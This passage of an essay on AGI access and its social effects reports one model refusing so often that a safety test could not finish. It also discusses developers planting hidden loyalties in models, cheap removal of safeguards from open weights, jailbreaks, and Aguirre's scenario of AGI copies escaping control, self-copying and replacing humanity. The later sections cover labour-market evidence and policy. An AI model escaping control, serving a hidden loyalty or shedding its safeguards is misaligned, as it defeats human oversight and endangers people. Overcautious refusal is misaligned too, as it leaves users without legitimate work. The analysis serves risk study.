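The second step is the weakest at first. AGI does cognitive work, but holding a capital city takes physical force, so a company with the only AGI and no robots would still need soldiers. A head of state already has soldiers and might need AI only to replace the officers who would refuse an illegal order. Over ten years, factories could also build drones and robots to replace many of the soldiers. The danger therefore grows the longer the monopoly lasts, and it is greatest if the person who controls the AGI also commands an army.

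Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers check their systems for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones with several institutions, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Sharing helps only if the shared systems are trustworthy. If the courts, the newspapers and the opposition all used the same model, and it had a hidden loyalty to its developer, sharing it would give the developer more power.

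Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects people to get nearly everything they read through AI systems. He thinks that letting a few companies control those systems is more dangerous in the short term than any misuse of open-source AI. That is a reasonable worry about news and culture, but we can't infer much about AGI from a comparison of short-term dangers.

Rulers might also neglect people without staging a coup. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their rulers with votes or revolt. If AI did the work and the policing, people would no longer bring in this money, and their threats would weaken. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries that live off oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

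Resource-rich countries have fared very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, a democracy, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil.

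Drago and Laine reply that Norway had honest, capable institutions before it found oil, and that few countries do. They attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt, which surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove. The point about Norway is partly reassuring, because AGI may well arrive first in a country with working elections. But oil never replaced Norway's soldiers and civil servants, as AGI could, so even a good democracy would face a new situation.

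This argument concerns who owns the income from AGI more than how many organisations have it. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, raises the same worry and concludes that AI should be available to everyone. Free AGI would give people excellent advice and teaching but do much less for their bargaining power, because someone with a laptop would be competing with companies running the same system on a million chips.

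### The case against wide access

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Scientists couldn't have kept the method secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it. Governments couldn't have removed all the glass and metal, and some people would have used the bomb.

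Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

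- States can't reliably stop every person or small group from committing a terrible crime.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He describes four ways it could happen, and each fits some of the three worlds better than others.

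| Bostrom's type | What goes wrong | Where AGI would make it most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | A few destructive people can cause mass destruction | The download world |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking first | The world with a dozen holders |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | The download world |
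| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger that its makers miss | Any of them, including the world with one developer |

Narrow access therefore protects best against the first type. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that would be at least 8,000 people. If one person in a thousand could run an AGI well enough to plan an attack, and motive and ability were unrelated, about eight people would have both.

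Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the number could lie anywhere within several powers of ten. If the range spans three to six powers of ten, each equally likely, halving the number of attackers would reduce the chance of devastation by $\log_{10}(2)/6$ to $\log_{10}(2)/3$, or 5 to 10 percentage points. Bostrom gives a similar figure for halving the number of people with destructive motives. By the same reasoning, a restriction on AGI has to cut access a hundredfold or a thousandfold to make much difference to this risk. Vetting every user might achieve that, but a filter that half of all attackers can get around would only halve their number.

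Bostrom's general solution is much more drastic. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, and a global institution would need to be able to restrain states. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He warns that such a system could help despots survive, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Guarding against the dangers of wide access could therefore create the kind of power that critics of narrow access fear. Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits of his solution outweigh its dangers.

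In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extremes. Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Hanson's objection is a good reason not to build the panopticon now. It is weaker against restrictions on AGI, because past trends come from a world in which small groups had to find their own experts.

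The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a more specific argument in AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025):

1. If a developer releases AGI, or fails to prevent a leak, people will copy it widely.
2. Somebody will remove its safeguards, because the training methods that put them in can also take them out.
3. Criminals, terrorists and hostile states will then have experts in every dangerous field.
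4. An AGI can also earn money, rent computers and copy itself, so some copies will slip out of human control.
5. These copies will improve themselves and eventually replace people as the dominant beings on Earth, much as an invasive species takes over an undefended habitat.

The evidence for the second step is strong. Aguirre notes that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can at least repair the weaknesses.

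AGI would give defenders the same expertise as attackers, but Aguirre argues that the United States and its allies would gain less from it than a group with no experts, because they already have excellent virologists and physicists. That is true of a national laboratory but not of a rural hospital. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the broader claim that open models help defenders is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

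The last two steps are much less certain. An escaped copy would have to compete for money and chips with AGIs that people still controlled, which would start with far more of both. Aguirre's argument would be stronger if controlled systems began to fail as well, perhaps because they shared the same flaw. To avoid the choice between narrow and wide access, Aguirre (2025) proposes in *Keep the Future Human* that nobody build AGI or superintelligence, and that developers build other kinds of AI instead.

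### Why openness can help now and hurt later

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explains how openness can have opposite effects at different times. In the short run, publishing code and research is mostly good, because sharing an algorithm costs almost nothing and any number of people can use it at once. Over a few years the effect on progress is less clear, because researchers duplicate less of each other's work but companies may invest less in ideas their rivals can copy.

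Openness could be dangerous close to AGI because it brings competitors closer together. Suppose a developer has a working AGI but needs six more months to make it safe. With a one-year lead, it can wait and still be ahead. If its rivals have all its methods, it will fall behind if it waits, or if it uses a safe version that runs a hundred times more slowly. The biggest laboratories are already so close together that the leader could lose its place by pausing for six months. If a dozen groups have AGI and each independently has a 90 percent chance of waiting, the chance that all of them wait is $0.9^{12}$, or about 28 percent.

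Openness also makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise AGI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the original reasons for founding OpenAI. But this benefit depends on whether chips or ideas are scarce. If everyone has the same algorithms and chips are scarce, the people and states that are already rich will have the most AI. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small team that finds it can add it to everyone else's openly shared work and build AGI first.

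A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing now and stopping when AGI is close. Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share AGI.

But a developer can be open about some things and secretive about others. Bostrom thinks publishing safety methods is almost entirely good, and that openness about a project's goals and governance builds trust. Announcing capabilities helps society prepare, although it may speed up the race. A developer that kept its AGI's weights secret could still tell the public what the system can do and who gives it orders. Courts and legislators can't check what they don't know about, so in the ten-year world this disclosure would make the monopoly considerably less dangerous.

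### Arrangements between one owner and everyone

Several governments or institutions could govern one AGI together. Suppose seven keyholders each have a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, and any major use of the system needs five of them to agree. The chance that at least five are corrupt is about 1 in 5,700, compared with 1 in 10 for a single owner. If each honest keyholder also had a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a good decision, the group would fail to approve it about 3 percent of the time. Requiring all seven to agree would raise this to 52 percent. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent, so they would not hold if one government appointed most of the keyholders. Shared governance also requires proof that nobody has a second copy of the system, and it fails if the country that hosts the data centre seizes the facility.

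Providers could also give everyone hosted access to AGI and monitor how it is used. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, where a few closely supervised companies would make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it. For AGI, this would need secure weights, enough chips to serve the public, and providers that catch attackers without spying on everyone else. Attackers might still get past the monitoring, or a provider might use its records to blackmail people and cut off its critics' access. Several competing providers and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of abuse by providers. The arrangement would work only until somebody published an equivalent model.

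Society could instead spread the benefits widely and leave control with a few. A public fund might own shares in the AGI company and pay everyone a dividend, much as Norway's oil fund shares wealth without dividing the oil fields among citizens. Bostrom adds that developers have less reason to cut corners on safety if they expect to share in a rival's success, which they could arrange by owning stock in one another. A company's promise to share the benefits would be hard to enforce, because the company would have to keep it after becoming very powerful. *The Intelligence Curse* observes that OpenAI was originally meant to distribute its profits above a cap to the world, but by 2025 was changing its structure to remove the cap.

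Governments could enforce the sharing through taxes, but citizens would then depend on the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that a state financed by its citizens' work needs their cooperation. If its revenue came from AI companies instead and it paid citizens an allowance, it would have economic power over them. Voters would have to keep control of the state without the leverage that their work had given them.

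Finally, several developers could hold one another in check if their systems were roughly equal and a state were strong enough to enforce the law on all of them. Bostrom compares people without such a state to the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which had to join a strong coalition and hope that it won. Developers that borrow from one another may also build AGIs with the same flaw, so that all the systems fail together. And competition between powerful systems doesn't necessarily protect anyone else, just as rivalry among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

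Hosted access through several providers looks like the most practical of these arrangements, since it already exists for weaker models. A country could combine it with profit-sharing, which would probably last longest because it doesn't depend on keeping the technology exclusive.

### Losing influence without a coup

Wide access to AI might prevent a coup but still leave people with little say over their lives. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They observe that economies, states and cultures now serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. As AI replaces people, they lose influence as voters and consumers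 as well as workers.

This can happen without anyone planning it, through decisions that each make sense to the person making them. A company that lets AI make its purchasing decisions may beat one that waits for a manager, and a government may automate its army because its neighbour has done so. Giving everyone an AGI wouldn't remove these incentives and could strengthen them, because every company's competitors would have one too.

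In a mild outcome, people would remain wealthy, perhaps wealthier than ever, but would have less and less say in what the economy produces or what the laws are. This loss of control could be hard to notice, because growth, crime figures and public services might all improve. In a severe outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and even basic needs would become hard to afford.

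Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output and of major decisions, requiring human oversight of critical choices, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the money it costs, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

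Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out most of what societies do under pressure. The scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People would notice what was happening to them, argue about it and organise against it. They might even act before the technology arrived, as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down. He therefore expects conflict, reversals and large differences between countries instead of a smooth decline.

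He is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth, and there is plenty of historical evidence for this. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress protests and that companies could use their new wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Which side is right may depend on when people resist. Dockers can close a port and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd while the port and the army still need them. If every employer and government could download AGI within six months, people might have this leverage for much less time than if AGI spread over ten years.

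## Work, income and personal preparation

Most people depend on work more for income than for political leverage. How AGI spreads will affect both how much they earn from it and what that money buys.

### Who gains at each stage of access

Suppose 20 translators in one city each translate 50 business contracts a month at $100 apiece and earn $5,000. At a price of $P$ dollars, customers order $20(150 - P)$ contracts a month, or 1,000 at the translators' price. Then an AGI becomes able to translate a contract for $10 of computation. The translators' next-best jobs pay $4,200 a month, so they will leave the trade if the price falls below $84.

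| | Translators only | One AGI provider | Many AGI providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per contract | $100 | $80 | $15 |
| Contracts per month | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,700 |
| AGI providers' total monthly profit | None | $98,000 | $13,500 |
| Customers' total monthly gain | $25,000 | $49,000 | $182,250 |
| A translator's monthly wage | $5,000 | $4,200 in a new job | $4,200 or less in a new job |

Customers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid. A lone provider charges $80 because any other price would earn it less. Competition then pushes the price towards cost, and most of the provider's profit turns into savings for customers.

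The translators lose their trade as soon as the first provider undercuts them, so restricting AGI to one company doesn't protect them. Wider access hurts them mainly if cheap AGI displaces workers in many trades at once and those workers all apply for the same $4,200 jobs, which would lower that wage. In both cases, others easily gain more than the $16,000 a month that the translators lose between them, but nobody has to compensate the translators. If the provider is foreign, the translators' government may not even be able to tax its profit.

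The earlier access stages are less visible to workers. A developer that uses AGI only internally might translate its own contracts but not sell translations. Under managed access, a vetted agency might pay the developer $60 per contract and charge customers $83, just low enough to drive translators out of the market. The agency would keep $23, the developer would make $50 after costs, and customers would save only $17.

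Businesses that use AI today seem to expect to keep much of the gain. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and moderately fewer jobs, but no significant fall in their selling prices. That may be because they expected other costs to rise, and competition could force their prices down anyway.

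At the open-weights stage, a translator could download the AGI and start a business with it. But at a margin of $5 per contract, the translator would need 840 contracts a month to match a monthly wage of $4,200, and the whole market would support only about three such businesses.

More of the translators would keep their jobs if a person still had to check every contract. If checking takes a fifth as long as translating and pays the old wage, it adds $20 to the price. Customers then order 2,300 translations a month at $35 each, which is enough work for about nine of the original twenty translators.

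### What has happened to young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

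Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$), compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent.

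Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people mainly use it to help with their own work. High interest rates or remote work alone can't easily explain that pattern.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured what AI caused. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Between the most and least exposed occupations, the relative decline for young workers was about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduced it to 9, and further adjustments left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, or AI may be affecting them because it is good at what universities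 teach.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected the AI explanation for an earlier version of these results. A US Census working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found that up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment might come from changes in monetary policy. It also found that hiring of young workers dropped abruptly around ChatGPT's release. Few employers could have reorganised their work around the chatbot within weeks, so the timing fits an AI effect less well than it seems to, although some may have stopped hiring because of what they expected it to do.

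France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares permanent hires in occupations more and less exposed to AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations, which include translators, interpreters and journalists, lost about 75,000 permanent hires a year.

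Endings of permanent contracts also fell, by 23 percent compared with 6 percent. This may explain part of the drop in hiring, since a firm that loses fewer people has fewer to replace. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* that women hold 63 percent of the jobs most exposed to AI in France but 49.5 percent of all jobs.

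By contrast, Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that Canadian firms have been hiring less since chatbots became popular, but this too was regardless of exposure. A later Statistics Canada study of youth hiring found little evidence that AI was to blame for its decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

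Other causes are plausible in Canada. Mehdi and Frenette mention trade tensions with the United States and rapid demographic change, and *The Weakest Link* argues that a surge in temporary residents increased competition for the jobs young people usually take. Still, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble than before getting jobs highly exposed to AI, while job separations stayed about equal across occupations. This effect could still be too small to change total employment.

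Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced some entry-level hiring, but they show no general loss of jobs. They are a poor guide to the effects of AGI because the models involved could do only part of most jobs, which left experienced people with an advantage that AGI might remove. The method also relies on comparing workers who are exposed to AI with those who are not. If AGI affected nearly every office job at once, employment might fall in both groups and the measured gap could be close to zero. Researchers would then have to look at total employment, wages and labour's share of income.

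### Policies that assume there are other jobs

Wage insurance pays people who take a worse-paid job part of the difference in wages. If it covered half, a translator whose pay fell from $5,000 to $4,200 a month would get $400 a month. The United States has offered this to some workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme paid for itself.

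Retraining has a mixed record. Lawrence Katz and colleagues found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent in randomised trials of American programmes that screened applicants and trained them for particular industries. Hyman's study of workers displaced by trade found that retraining raised their earnings considerably at first, but that the yearly gain had disappeared after a decade.

Both policies are better suited to a slow spread of AI. A course that costs $12,000 in fees and lost pay and raises earnings by $500 a month takes two years to pay for itself. If AGI takes over the new job after 18 months, the student has lost $3,000. Wage insurance is more robust because nobody has to guess which occupations will survive, but it pays nothing to people who can't find work. Governments also have trouble judging how much help people will need. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, concluded in 2026 that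 existing studies could not determine AI's total effect on employment.

Shorter hours spread the remaining work among more people. In a trial published in 2025, 141 organisations in six countries cut working hours for six months without cutting pay, and nearly 2,900 employees reported less burnout and more job satisfaction. The organisations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones that could reduce hours most easily. The trial also provides little evidence about whether shorter hours create jobs, and studies of France's move to a 35-hour week have not found a clear rise in employment. In the translation example, all twenty translators could keep working if each did less than half the hours, but somebody would have to make up the lost pay.

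### Policies for a world with less work

Cash transfers help whether AGI spreads quickly or slowly, provided that a government can fund them. In an American trial run by the non-profit OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. The $1,000 group worked about one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Critics see this as a serious drawback because other people have to earn the money, but the reduction in work would matter much less if AGI had made work scarce.

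No trial has tested payments to a whole country whose jobs are disappearing. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3 trillion a year, around a tenth of national output. A government that tried this before AGI had raised output would need large tax increases. It could instead pass a law now that starts payments automatically if employment falls by a set amount, so that it doesn't have to predict when jobs will disappear.

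Public ownership stakes in AGI companies pay best if access to AGI stays narrow. In the translation example, a 10 percent stake in the only AGI provider earns $9,800 a month, while a 10 percent stake in all the competing providers earns $1,350. The returns of a fund that also owned chips, land and ordinary companies would depend less on which companies succeeded. A government would have to buy early, because share prices will rise once investors expect AGI, and it would lose money if those investors were wrong.

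Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, so this is weak evidence about the effects of payments large enough to live on.

Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power that they could use, sell or donate. The share would be valuable only while chips are scarce. If hardware keeps improving 1.41-fold a year, a fixed amount of computation worth $100 a month would sell for about $50 after two years, though better algorithms would let its owner do more with it. Many people would probably sell their share to the same few companies, which would turn the scheme into a cash transfer whose value changed with the price of chips. Nobody has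 tried it on a national scale.

### Steps that help on any timetable

Forecasts are too uncertain for people to know whether AGI will reach their occupation in two years or twenty, but some preparations are worthwhile in either case.

Savings are the clearest example, because they cover rent during a job search, whatever caused the job loss. In the US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, 55 percent of adults had set aside enough for three months' expenses. Advice to save more is of little use to many of the rest unless their income rises.

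There is less evidence on which skills to learn. In a 2025 guide, Benjamin Todd recommends skills that AI finds hard, that help people put AI to use, that produce things people would want much more of, and that others can't learn quickly. His examples include leadership, good judgement and complicated physical work. He reasons sensibly from economics and AI's present weaknesses, but nobody has tracked whether people who took the advice did better. AGI would by definition be good at most of the cognitive skills on his list.

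Learning to check AI's work is useful as long as people remain responsible for the result, but it is hard because it requires knowing the subject well enough to notice a plausible mistake. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants that included a business problem chosen so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it, and a short training session did not prevent this.

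Security habits matter more as hacking skill spreads. Installing software updates promptly is worthwhile because many attacks begin within a week of a flaw's disclosure. Families can also agree on a way to confirm an urgent request for money, since software can imitate a relative's voice.

Friends and acquaintances help people find work and cope without it. An experiment that varied the contacts LinkedIn recommended to some 20 million users found that moderately weak ties led to more new jobs than close ones. It is unknown whether that would hold when whole occupations are shrinking, because a translator's contacts, for example, may mostly be other translators.

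More people worry about AI than prepare for it. In an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of American workers were worried about its future use at work. About half had taken training in the previous year, but only a quarter of those, or roughly one worker in eight, said the training was related to AI. DG Trésor reports that 62 percent of people in France think AI puts jobs at risk.

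### Bets on one timetable

Other choices pay off only if AGI spreads at a particular speed.

| Choice | If AGI spreads quickly | If AGI spreads slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Leave university to start earning now | Several years' pay before wages fall | No degree in a market that still rewards one |
| Begin ten years of training for a licensed profession | The work may have changed before the training ends | A secure, well-paid career |
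| Stop saving for retirement | Little harm if AGI makes everyone rich, a disaster if it only makes its owners rich | Poverty in old age |
| Put all one's savings into one AI company | A fortune or nothing, depending on the company and on how long it stays ahead | Probably a loss if the price assumed fast growth |

We would avoid any choice that can't be reversed and would be ruinous if AGI arrived sooner or later than expected. Stopping retirement saving is such a choice, even for someone who is sure that AGI is close, because a fast arrival doesn't guarantee them a share of the wealth. A student who wants to join a start-up can often take a year's leave instead of dropping out. Betting on one timetable may be reasonable for someone with large savings.

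Owning some AI shares as part of a broad fund is a modest hedge against losing one's wages to AI. But as the translation example shows, if competition turns the profits into lower prices, shareholders gain little from their shares and benefit mainly as customers.

### Schooling, lost skills and purpose

Schools have to prepare children for jobs ten or fifteen years away, so relying on one forecast is especially risky for them. Reading, mathematics and the ability to judge an argument are useful however quickly AI advances, even if no job requires them. How pupils use AI affects whether they learn these skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the comparison group in practice sessions, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without the chatbot.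 A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

Experts can lose skills too. Doctors at four Polish clinics found growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI to spot them. Afterward, they found growths in 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. The loss may not matter to patients if the AI is always available, but it matters a great deal if a foreign provider withdraws the service or if the doctors are supposed to be checking the AI.

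The fall in entry-level hiring could cause a slower loss of the same kind. A firm that trains no junior staff today will have few experienced ones in ten years. That is fine if AGI can do senior work by then, but otherwise the firm will have saved some salaries and will lack people it badly needs. Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to other firms and hire the people they train. The young people left out may be affected longest. *The Weakest Link* cites a large body of research showing that a bad start in the labour market can have lasting effects.

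Income may not replace everything that people get from a job. In an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some people weekly cash, others paid work with about the same weekly income, and a control group neither. Work improved mental well-being much more than cash alone, and 66 percent of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. But refugees in a camp have very little else to do, while many retired people elsewhere live happily without a job. A society that lost paid work gradually would have time to build up the clubs, volunteering and study that fill a retired person's week. If the jobs disappeared within two or three years, many people would have free time before these were in place and would have to fill it on their own.
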